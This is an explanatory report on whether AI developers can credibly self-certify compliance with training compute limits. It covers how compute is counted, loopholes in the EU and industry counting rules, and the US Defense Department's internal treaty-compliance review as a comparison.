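# Self-certification of compliance with limits on AI training compute

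## Compute limits and what it means to certify one's own compliance

A compute limit caps the amount of computation an organisation (the developer) may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several groups of researchers and campaigners have proposed such caps for an international agreement, mostly because they fear that much more capable models could cause catastrophic harm or escape human control. Any such limit needs a way to check that developers comply. The cheapest is self-certification, in which the developer reviews its own training activity and signs a formal statement that it stayed under the cap. The US Department of Defense already does something similar for arms control, with internal compliance review groups that check its activities against the treaties that bind the United States.

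### Training and the count of operations

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the developer passes large amounts of data through the network while an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs these steps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

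The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and each step up in the exponent means ten times as much arithmetic. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the leading models of late 2026 at about 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks was arguing against a low threshold, and many developers do not publish the totals needed to check his figure.

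Developers also use computation outside the main training run. They usually refine the model afterwards, in a stage called post-training, for example by fine-tuning it on a narrower set of data. Once users have access, each answer the model produces takes further computation, called inference.

### Why policy makers chose compute

Training compute roughly tracks what a model can do. Researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance jumped only when training compute reached around 2×10²² FLOP. Compute is therefore a proxy for capability and, less directly, for danger.

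Compute's practical advantages as a target for regulation probably count for more. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, whereas AI chips are physical objects. Large training runs need thousands of them in data centres that use a lot of power, which makes the activity detectable. Suppliers can withhold chips, developers can measure and report how much computation they use, and only a few firms control key steps in making the chips. Because large training runs are expensive, a rule aimed at very large amounts of compute also leaves out universities and small companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop.

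Developers also know early how much compute a training run will use. They estimate it from the model's design and the amount of data before they commit the chips, and a recital in the European Union's AI Act notes that providers can tell before training ends whether a model will pass the Act's threshold. A developer is therefore unlikely to cross a limit by pure accident, and an internal review can examine the plan for a run as well as the record of it.

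### Limits and thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute that a developer may exceed only if it meets certain requirements, such as reporting the run or testing the model. A compute limit is an amount that the developer may not exceed at all.

As of early December 2026, no law in force caps training compute. The laws that use the measure set thresholds instead. Under the EU AI Act, for instance, providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must assess risks and report incidents. The closest US legislation comes to a cap is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would halt the training of systems at or above 10²⁵ operations, a figure that a new federal secretary would adjust every year. Sanders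 and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, call this part a pause that would last until a federal regulator is running and has established clear rules. Both versions of the bill went to committee, and Sanders intends to revive the legislation in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would impose duties such as incident reporting and outside review.

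Limits on training compute appear mostly in proposals for international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals and finds that four include a specific figure. The lowest cap is in an agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Al Ramiah and colleagues set a cap ten times higher in their plan for a "pause button". The highest cap appears in both *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre.

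| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Licensing or monitoring above | Cap on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

The strictest and loosest caps differ by a factor of a thousand. If Sacks's estimate is about right, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would hold the leading developers near their present scale. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would rule out repeating GPT-4's training run from several years ago, which used about twenty times that much. The speed caps limit how fast a developer can accumulate FLOP. A cluster running at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

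Some earlier proposals set even lower thresholds. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals from 2023 onwards and found figures as low as 10²¹ FLOP, though these generally mark where regulation starts. Whether a threshold starts regulation or acts as a limit can also depend on the developer. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would have a joint international laboratory develop models above 10²³ FLOP and would prohibit all models above 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP. A private company excluded from the laboratory's work would therefore be limited to 10²³ FLOP.

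This difference affects how far a signed certification can be trusted. A developer that has passed a threshold can admit it and still comply by performing the required duties, but one that has passed a limit can't admit it without admitting a violation, so it has more reason to sign a false certification.

### Is compute the right thing to limit?

The main objection to a fixed compute limit is that the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that pace, a result that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 6×10²³ after three years, or four doublings. A fixed limit would therefore permit more capable models each year.

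Post-training adds to the problem because many techniques improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improve it more than a twentyfold increase would, while using far less compute. Developers can also shift compute from training to inference by letting a model do more work on each question. Some specialised models raise a separate difficulty because they need so little compute that no practical limit would catch them. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took a minimal amount compared with the largest language models.

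Supporters of limits reply that the number can change. Scholefield and Barten's review mentions one proposal that the parties meet annually in Geneva to reconsider it, and another from the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler that regulators revisit thresholds as often as every couple of months. Drafters can also widen what a rule counts. The EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in the total, and Scher and colleagues set a separate cap for post-training.

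This answers part of the objection, since regular revision can keep up with algorithmic progress if that progress is fairly steady. It does much less to address inference compute, which is used after the training compute has been counted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly concludes that rules tied only to training compute will need continuous adjustment and, eventually, a supplement based on what models can do. Revision also makes compliance harder to check. As the limit falls, smaller facilities become capable of breaking it, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that hidden facilities become much harder to find as they shrink. Outsiders would then have to trust more signatories, with fewer physical traces that could reveal a false statement.

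One could instead limit capability directly. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in November 2026 that society limit how far the intelligence of AI systems may exceed that of humans. Such a limit would address the danger more directly, but it would be poorly suited to certification at present. Evaluators can reliably measure capabilities only after training, they have no standard method, and different tests can give different answers. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, has cautioned that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A compute total, by contrast, is either above or below the limit once the parties have agreed on how to count.

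### Who holds the evidence and who signs

Suppose an agreement sets a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips for two million seconds, or about 23 days. If each chip averages 4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the run uses 8×10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth below the limit. The evidence for that total is the run's logs, the records of which chips were used and for how long, and the bills. Nearly all of it is stored on the developer's own systems.

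A declaration is a signed statement of facts that a company sends to the authority, giving the number of chips, the training dates and the total compute. It does not include a judgment on whether the company complied.

With self-certification, the company also judges whether it complied. A compliance review group inside the company might read the logs, question the engineers who ran the training and recommend whether to certify. A senior officer then signs a statement that the company kept to the limit. The review may be thorough, but the evidence stays inside the company and outsiders receive only the conclusion.

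In a third-party audit, an outside firm examines the developer's records and signs its own opinion. The developer may still choose the firm, pay it and decide which records to hand over. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill that addresses the payment problem. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the bill would let developers pay evaluators from a government registry only if the payment did not depend on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, but an evaluator may still want to please it to win next year's contract.

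Independent verification requires a checker that the developer does not control and evidence that the developer cannot freely shape. For the example run, an international inspectorate might obtain the chip-hours that a cloud company billed, or rerun part of the declared training and compare the results. The inspectorate would sign the finding. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) names the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as perhaps the closest existing agreement to a limit on frontier AI. That treaty had elaborate verification provisions.

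Actual arrangements often mix these forms. Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, and in December they agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety. Each also aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These steps concern safety controls and set no compute limit. They combine internal review with third-party audit, but they fall short of independent verification because the companies hire the auditors and the committees belong to their own boards.

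### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can mislead in two ways. First, it can lack correctness, meaning that what the developer declared is false. This would be the case if the 10,000 chips in the example really ran for 35 days, making the true total about 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP. An auditor with genuine logs has a fair chance of noticing the discrepancy.

Now suppose the chips did run for 23 days, as declared, but the developer then moved the model to rented chips in another country and trained it for another 5×10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 1.3×10²⁵, well over the limit. Every line of the declaration is true, and an auditor who compares the declared run with its logs will find that they match. But the declaration lacks completeness, meaning that it leaves out something that had to be declared.

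Koopmanschap and Barten draw a similar distinction for whole facilities. Most existing chips would come under an agreement's control through the parties' own declarations, and auditors could check the declared runs for false statements. Finding undeclared chips is a separate task, and if it fails, the agreement covers only the computation that its members choose to show. Completeness matters especially for a certificate of compliance with a limit, because the developer is claiming that none of its runs, on its own chips or anyone else's, exceeded the limit. A review group can confirm this only for the runs it can see, and a team hiding a run would presumably hide it from the review group too.

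Even so, a certificate may give an outsider some evidence of compliance, depending on how likely a developer in breach would be to sign one. Suppose that a compliant developer always signs, and that an outsider puts the chance of compliance at 80 per cent before reading the certificate. If a developer in breach would also sign nine times out of ten, the certificate should raise that estimate only to about 82 per cent. If a developer in breach would sign just one time in ten, because the review group would object or the officer would fear prosecution, the estimate should rise to about 98 per cent, even though the certificate's wording might be identical in both cases.

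## Counting the computation in a training run

A developer can calculate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of data it processed, or from the chips used and how long they ran. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that both methods are approximate, because software settings and chip instructions also affect the number of operations. When a run is close to a compute limit, a small difference in the method or the records can determine whether it complies.

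### From the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters are the weights plus a few other adjustable numbers. A dense model uses every parameter for every token, and for such a model the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training.

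The 6 comes from the number of operations needed per weight per token. In the forward pass, where the model makes a prediction, it multiplies an incoming number by the weight and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. The backward pass traces the error in the prediction back through the network. It takes one multiplication and one addition to calculate how the weight should change, and another pair to carry the error to the previous layer, which brings the total to about six.

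D counts tokens again each time the model trains on them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion.

The formula gives the wrong total when training takes more or less than six operations per parameter and token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, so P should include only the active parameters. If 40 billion out of 400 billion are active, using all 400 billion overstates the computation tenfold. If a developer freezes some parameters while training the rest, each frozen parameter needs about four operations per token instead of six. Image models that apply the same parameters to many patches of a picture need far more than six.

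The simple formula also undercounts the computation used to train on long texts. Most language models are transformers, which compare each token with the ones before it (a mechanism called attention), so the work per token grows with the length of the text. For a standard transformer, the extra work as a fraction of the simple count is roughly the text length in tokens divided by twelve times the network's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). At a width of 16,000, texts of 8,000 tokens add about 4 per cent and texts of 131,000 tokens add nearly 70 per cent. The Commission's footnote on when the simple formula holds compares text length with the number of parameters instead of the width. This looks like a mistake, because any modern language model would pass that test even on texts long enough to make the formula badly wrong.

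### From the hardware

The second method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

The computation in a training run, in FLOP, is N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the running time in seconds, H is the peak FLOP/s of one chip and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieves. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data to arrive from memory or for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models between 20 and 60 per cent. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

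This method covers whatever the chips did, including techniques nobody foresaw when the rule was written, and it reveals less about the model's design. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend it to regulators for those reasons. But it can't separate arithmetic that counts toward the limit from arithmetic that doesn't, and it leaves out work on chips the developer has no access to, such as those running another company's model.

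Erben and colleagues applied both methods to 23 models with enough published detail and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A developer with complete records should do better, but how much better depends on the utilisation figure.

### A run that falls on both sides of a limit

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters, subject to a limit of 4×10²⁵ FLOP. If it declares that it trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the first method gives 6 × (4×10¹¹) × (1.5×10¹³) = 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP, which is 10% below the limit.

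The developer used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of 990 TFLOP/s (9.9×10¹⁴ FLOP/s). At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips together perform about 6.3×10¹⁸ FLOP/s and need 5.68 million seconds, or about 66 days, to complete the run. The two methods agree, and the compliance review group recommends certification.

Then a reviewer finds a report of 45 per cent utilisation. With the same chips and 66 days, the hardware method now gives about 4.05×10²⁵ FLOP, which breaches the limit. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and days could only place the total between 1.8×10²⁵ and 5.4×10²⁵ FLOP, given the typical range of utilisation.

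The reviewer first has to find out what the 45 per cent measures. Engineers often use model FLOP utilisation, which is the number of tokens processed per second times the operations each token should need, divided by the chips' peak rate. If the 45 per cent is model FLOP utilisation, the run processed 2.97 million tokens per second instead of 2.64 million. Over 66 days, the total would be 16.9 trillion tokens, and the declaration understates it by 1.9 trillion. The training log would show this, because it records the number of training steps and the tokens in each. The reviewer could check the log against the dates of saved copies of the model and the record of what data went in.

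This also means that the hardware method isn't always an independent check. If utilisation is calculated from the token count, the hardware method is the first formula rearranged, so the two results must agree even if the token count is wrong.

The 45 per cent might instead come from counters on the chips, which register all arithmetic, including work that the rule leaves out. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results in the forward pass and calculating them again in the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the number of operations per parameter and token from six to eight. Repeating three-eighths of it raises the total by 12.5 per cent, which would explain the entire gap. Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, guidance from an industry body of leading AI developers, excludes this recomputation on the grounds that it saves memory without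 making the model more capable, and the Commission excludes it too. In that case, the run used 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP and complied. The training code and its settings would show how much the chips recalculated.

A third possibility is that the chips also did other work, such as testing an older model. The scheduling records show which job each chip had at each hour, so they could settle this unless two jobs shared a chip. Erben and colleagues note that current tools can't split the utilisation between jobs in that case. A cloud company's bills would help little with any of these explanations, since they cover the number of chips and hours, which nobody here disputes.

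Even with complete and honest records, whether a training run complies can depend on the formula used to count its computation. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, but used texts of 131,000 tokens for about 5 per cent of the training. Erben and colleagues calculate 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP with a simple formula and 4.06×10²⁵ with a detailed one that includes the extra computation for attention. They call the difference small, and for most purposes it is, but under a limit of 4×10²⁵ FLOP the run would comply only if the simple formula were used.

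### What belongs in the total

The rule also has to say which computation counts. For models that may pose systemic risk, the Commission's general principle is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test, which includes only computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The Frontier Model Forum offers a shorter list of principles. All three proposals were written for thresholds rather than limits, and they differ on several points.

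| | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned branches | excluded | excluded | excluded if only people learned from them |
| Generating private synthetic data | no specific rule | excluded if other models could reuse the data | included, with rejected samples |
| Training a teacher model | no specific rule | excluded | excluded |
| Combining separately trained models | included if the developer then trains them together | shared base included once; in some designs only the largest model | included |
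| Tolerance | approximations below 5% | untracked work below 20% | estimates within 30% |

**Failed and restarted runs.** Chips often break down during a large run. The developer then resumes from the last saved copy of the model and loses only the work done since that copy. When Meta trained Llama 3, failures every three hours reduced utilisation by an estimated 1 per cent, so it matters little whether a rule counts the lost computation.

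Abandoned branches matter much more. A developer may train a version of a model, dislike the result and start again with better settings. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu of the research organisation Epoch AI say the final run comes after experiments, synthetic data generation and models that the company never releases. Counting only the final run therefore leaves out most of a developer's research compute. Some researchers regard the industry's exclusions as loopholes that let developers omit substantial parts of development. They want developers to submit itemised accounts, though they would accept reasonable estimates and leave out resources that were already openly available.

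Excluding abandoned branches from the count is defensible for a threshold that triggers safety tests, because they contribute no weights to the model on sale. It makes less sense for a limit, because a developer that trains a model with 5×10²⁵ FLOP and then abandons it has still created a model above the limit. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, sets the same caps as Scher and colleagues and avoids this problem by applying them to every training run, whether or not anyone keeps the result. Its definition of a training run also includes large searches for the best settings. A limit could similarly apply to each branch separately and require the developer to list the ones it abandoned.

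**Post-training.** All three sets of rules count later training that changes the model's weights, but the amount of compute it takes varies greatly. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on example answers, one stage of its post-training, took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, the main run on general text. In the example, that would add 0.04×10²⁵ FLOP and leave the developer below the limit. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a joint piece with Google DeepMind policy writers, reports that DeepSeek used about a fifth as much compute on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero as on pre-training the underlying model. The same proportion would bring the total in the example to 4.32×10²⁵ FLOP.

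The date of the certificate also matters, because a developer could truthfully certify a run when pre-training ends and then exceed the limit months later through further training. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final EU guidelines, later training by the original provider counts as part of the same model. Certification under a compute limit would need the same rule, and the developer would have to sign again after each substantial round of training.

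In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, a scoring system rates them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes six. If the model generates ten attempts for each one it learns from, generation takes twenty operations for every six used for learning, so counting only the weight updates would miss more than three-quarters of the computation.

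The omission can be far larger when a model generates its own training data. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4×10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it, or 540 times as much for choosing as for learning. Erben and colleagues include self-play in the count because the moves depend on the model's state at the time. Self-play also counts under the Commission's principle.

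The two European documents conflict on synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the computation for all 100, because the developer needed them to find the ten. Erben and colleagues would exclude the computation for generating data that other models could reuse, although they acknowledge that the AI Act counts it. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for phi-4, a Microsoft model, took about 25 per cent of the pre-training compute budget. If the example developer used a quarter as much computation for synthetic data as for the main run, its total would be 4.5×10²⁵ FLOP under the Commission's rule and 3.6×10²⁵ with that computation excluded.

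The Commission also exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. The reason is practical, but the exemption lets a developer near the limit leave its own synthetic data out of the count by publishing it before training on it. Private synthetic data can also come from another company's model, as when GPT-4o generated the material for phi-4. A developer that buys such text can count the tokens but doesn't know how many operations each one took, so it would have to estimate the figure or ask the seller.

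**Models built from earlier models.** When a developer starts from existing weights or merges several models, the Commission adds the compute used to produce those weights to the new model's total. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They suggest counting only the largest component's total, 10²⁵, instead of the sum, 10²⁶, because, they argue, the combination mostly draws on existing abilities. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way. The sum is safer for a limit, because otherwise a developer could divide an illegal run into legal pieces and join them at the end.

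The EU's rule for companies that modify someone else's model would also work badly for counting compute toward a limit. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could add 10²⁵ FLOP to the 3.6×10²⁵ model in the example and stay below a third, even though the total would reach 4.6×10²⁵. For models with systemic risk, a modifier that can't find out or estimate the original compute may use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold instead. This determines who has the legal duties, but the modifier still has no total to certify.

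Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", creates the largest gap. Both the Commission and Erben and colleagues leave the teacher's training out of the student's total. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Excluding the teacher's training does less harm if the teacher also had to obey the limit. The risk comes from teachers trained before the limit took effect or in a country outside the agreement. Adding the teacher's full compute to every student's total would close this gap but put many small and fairly weak models over the limit.

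Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving roughly doubles the operations they perform per second. The hardware method therefore uses the peak rate for the format the developer used. If the example run had used 8-bit numbers throughout and a reviewer had applied the 16-bit peak, the result would be about half the true total.

The Commission, the Frontier Model Forum, and Erben and colleagues all count operations equally, whatever their number format. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It counts either the total number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If the conversion is proportional to the number of bits, as in the draft's measure of chip capacity, 32-bit training counts double, while 8-bit training still counts in full. This is stricter than counting all operations equally, though Erben and colleagues report that a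 model trained in 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained in 16 bits with the same number of operations.

Some experimental models replace most multiplications with simpler operations on one-bit weights. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16 for these models, but they derive that number from energy savings rather than a count of operations. A limit needs the actual count, which should include integer arithmetic, as it does in the Frontier Model Forum's principles.

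### How much error a rule can allow

The Commission lets providers choose any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. They must also document their assumptions and uncertainties. This is reasonable for the EU's purpose of deciding, often before training has finished, whether a provider must notify the Commission and take on further duties.

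If the same 30% margin applied under a limit of 4×10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could use as much as 4.68×10²⁵, report 3.6×10²⁵, and still have made an acceptable estimate. To ensure that the real total stayed below the limit, the reported figure could be no higher than about 3.08×10²⁵.

Erben and colleagues would require both methods and take the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two results multiplied together. The geometric mean of 3.6×10²⁵ and 4.05×10²⁵ is 3.82×10²⁵, so the disputed run would pass. Their annex instead recommends the harmonic mean, which gives almost the same result. Averaging makes sense when both errors are unintentional, but it lets a low figure from one method offset a high figure from the other. A developer could report 5.3×10²⁵ from the hardware and still stay within the limit if it claimed 3×10²⁵ from the model. Taking the higher figure would prevent this,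 provided the developer could first subtract any recomputation it can document.

Their allowance for minor work has a similar effect. A developer could certify that the work it didn't report in detail makes up less than 20 per cent of the total, which is itself a small self-certification. If the reported part is 3.6×10²⁵, the total could approach 4.5×10²⁵. Of the three tolerances, only the Frontier Model Forum's 5 per cent would keep the example below its limit.

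Outside measurement would not be precise enough to resolve such a narrow margin either. The estimator in *FLOP around and find out*, which uses signals such as power draw, had a median error of 10.4 per cent even on ordinary workloads. A better rule would require the developer to certify that the upper end of its estimate is below the limit. A developer with an uncertainty of 30 per cent would then give up almost a quarter of its allowance, compared with about a twentieth at 5 per cent, so developers would have a reason to keep good records.

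### Which disputes a better rule can settle

Two honest reviewers with the same complete records could still disagree about how to count recomputation, long texts, synthetic data, merged models and number formats. Those disputes come from the rule itself, so its drafters can prevent most of them by naming one formula, listing what it includes and setting the margin. New techniques will keep appearing, and Erben and colleagues warn that each definition encourages designs that satisfy its wording but not its purpose. They propose including new kinds of computation by default, with specific exemptions, so developers would have to argue for leaving something out.

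Even a well-drafted counting rule can't establish how many tokens the example run processed, whether a branch was really abandoned or its weights became the starting point for the final model, or which model generated the training data. A developer can apply the correct formula to false inputs, and can make those inputs consistent with each other. If it declared 15 trillion tokens and 40 per cent utilisation when the true figures were 16.9 trillion and 45 per cent, both methods would give 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing a provider's own figures can expose inconsistencies but can't detect fraud, and that direct checking would require access to the hardware.

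A precise rule still makes a certificate more useful, because it leaves the officer who signed it with one less excuse if the figure is wrong. Under a vague rule, an officer who certified 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP could later say that the company had used a different counting method. If the rule fixes the method and the logs record 16.9 trillion tokens, the officer has to explain why the certified figure left out 1.9 trillion of them.

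## How the US Department of Defense reviews its own treaty compliance, and how well it has worked

The United States has had an internal procedure for checking its weapons programmes against arms control treaties since 1972, when it reached its first strategic nuclear arms agreements with the Soviet Union. The Department of Defense's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Agreements* (2020), a ten-page order known as Directive 2060.01, contains the current rules. In August 2026, the official list, *DoW Issuances*, still listed the June 2020 edition. "DoW" stands for Department of War, the administration's new name for the department.

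### From a doubtful plan to a signed certificate

The under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees the buying and maintenance of weapons, runs the procedure. For each agreement that needs one, the under secretary appoints a Treaty Manager, who can chair two bodies. An implementation working group organises the work a treaty requires of the department, such as preparing bases for foreign inspectors. A compliance review group considers whether the treaty allows the department's activities. Both exist only "as necessary", so a treaty that rarely affects military work may have neither.

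The permanent members of a compliance review group come from the office of the under secretary for policy, the office of the General Counsel (the department's chief lawyer) and the staff of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. The budget and research offices send someone on request. Any part of the department whose work is affected sends a representative to present its view.

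Suppose a treaty restricts missile defences at sea, and the Navy wants to test-fire a new interceptor from a ship. The Navy has to seek clearance before it takes any action that "reasonably raises an issue" of compliance, including research and development as well as the test. If its staff are unsure whether they need clearance, they have to ask for it.

The request goes to the compliance review group. The General Counsel's office interprets the treaty, the policy office knows the department's negotiating positions, and the Joint Chiefs' representative gives military advice. The chair then sends the under secretary a recommendation and written rationale coordinated among the members. If the Navy or another part of the department with a stake disagrees, its view goes with the recommendation. The under secretary decides whether to certify that the planned test is consistent with the treaty.

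The rule about doubt is probably the most useful part of the procedure, because it stops a project manager from treating an unclear case as permitted. But someone on the project still has to notice the doubt. The under secretary must monitor all the department's activities and can order a review that nobody requested, which gives some protection against a manager who stays silent.

The heads of the armed services and other parts of the department also report periodically on their compliance, though the directive doesn't say how often. The under secretary for policy works with the review groups to prevent or answer complaints from other parties to a treaty. The same people may therefore have to judge an activity before it starts and help defend it afterwards. This gives them a reason to insist on a rationale that would survive a foreign government's questions, but it may also make them reluctant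 to reopen a case they once cleared.

Everyone in this chain works for the Secretary of Defense. The lawyers and the military representative don't report to the under secretary who buys the weapons, so they can object without contradicting their boss. However, they only advise. The directive doesn't require the department to publish a certificate or its rationale, and it sets no penalty for failing to request a review.

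### Secret programmes

A special access programme is a classified programme that only a short list of named people may know about. If a compliance question involves one, its managers contact the department's central office for such programmes and the chairman of a separate senior review group. The chairman coordinates with the ordinary compliance review group, but the directive doesn't specify how much that group's members learn.

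Under this arrangement, secret programmes must be reviewed too, which closes an obvious loophole. But secrecy also reduces the number of knowledgeable critics, whom the review needs. The Federation of American Scientists noted that a 2018 Air Force instruction required officials both to make sure that even the most tightly secured programmes met international obligations and to protect those programmes from "unnecessary or inadvertent" exposure during verification.

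### What changed between editions

The basic procedure predates the current directive. A 1973 order covered the first strategic arms agreements, and a classified 1977 instruction supplied the details. In 1992, the Department of Defense's *Implementation of, and Compliance With, Arms Control Agreements* replaced both with a single set of rules for all arms control agreements. Those rules already included the two kinds of group, the certificate, and the duty to seek clearance in case of doubt.

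The 1992 edition also made the General Counsel responsible for interpreting treaties. Before then, the under secretary for acquisition decided questions of interpretation after consulting the lawyers, so an official who wanted a weapon built could also decide what the treaty meant. Since 1992 the lawyers have decided these questions, though the under secretary still signs.

The Department of Defense's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Agreements* (2001) added the separate views of dissenting offices and the route for special access programmes. It also made protecting national security information a policy alongside compliance. The changes in 2020 were smaller. For example, activities that had to be "fully compliant" with agreements now have to be "fully consistent with U.S. obligations" under them. This may only be tidier drafting, although it does emphasise what the United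 States considers itself obliged to do.

### How the Navy prepares a case

Most of the work happens before a question reaches the department's compliance review group. The Department of the Navy's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Agreements* (2018) assigns the leading role to the director of Strategic Systems Programs, the office that develops and maintains submarine-launched nuclear missiles. The director or a deputy chairs a Naval Arms Control Review Board, whose members include lawyers, operational planners, Marine Corps officers, criminal investigators and the people who fund the programmes.

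In the interceptor example, the director's treaty office would check the project for conflicts with any agreement, and lawyers attached to the same organisation would then review it. The board would consider the project before Milestone A, the first formal decision to invest in the technology for a new weapon, when changing the design is still cheap. If a real question remained, the Navy would take it to the department's review group with a Navy lawyer present. The board also reports on compliance to the Navy's acquisition chief at least once a year.

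The Navy defines "arms control agreement" broadly, to include political commitments that aren't legally binding. Its instruction warns that neglecting such limits could lead to accidental violations, wasted money and international incidents. The risk of wasted money gives project managers a practical reason to cooperate, because a programme that spends years on a prohibited design loses the investment.

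The lead office builds strategic missiles, so its staff understand what a treaty on those missiles restricts and can spot a problem that a general lawyer would miss. The drawback is that they also run one of the programmes that such a treaty is most likely to constrain.

The Air Force has delegated the work further, to programme managers and bases. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Treaties and Agreements* (2026), programme managers submit their documents for a compliance check before every major acquisition milestone. Base commanders appoint a treaty compliance officer or a point of contact, who reports directly to them. The officers take computer-based training and reread the base's compliance plans every year. Where the arms control budget pays for the post, other duties may not interfere with it. These measures make it more likely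 that somebody will notice a compliance question early, which the written procedure can't ensure by itself.

### Missile defence tests: what the reviewers cleared

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only very limited defences against each other's long-range missiles. It prohibited them from developing, testing or deploying such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. In 1983 President Reagan began what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a large research programme on missile defence, much of it meant for space. The department then had to decide, for each experiment, how far it could go towards a system that the treaty prohibited.

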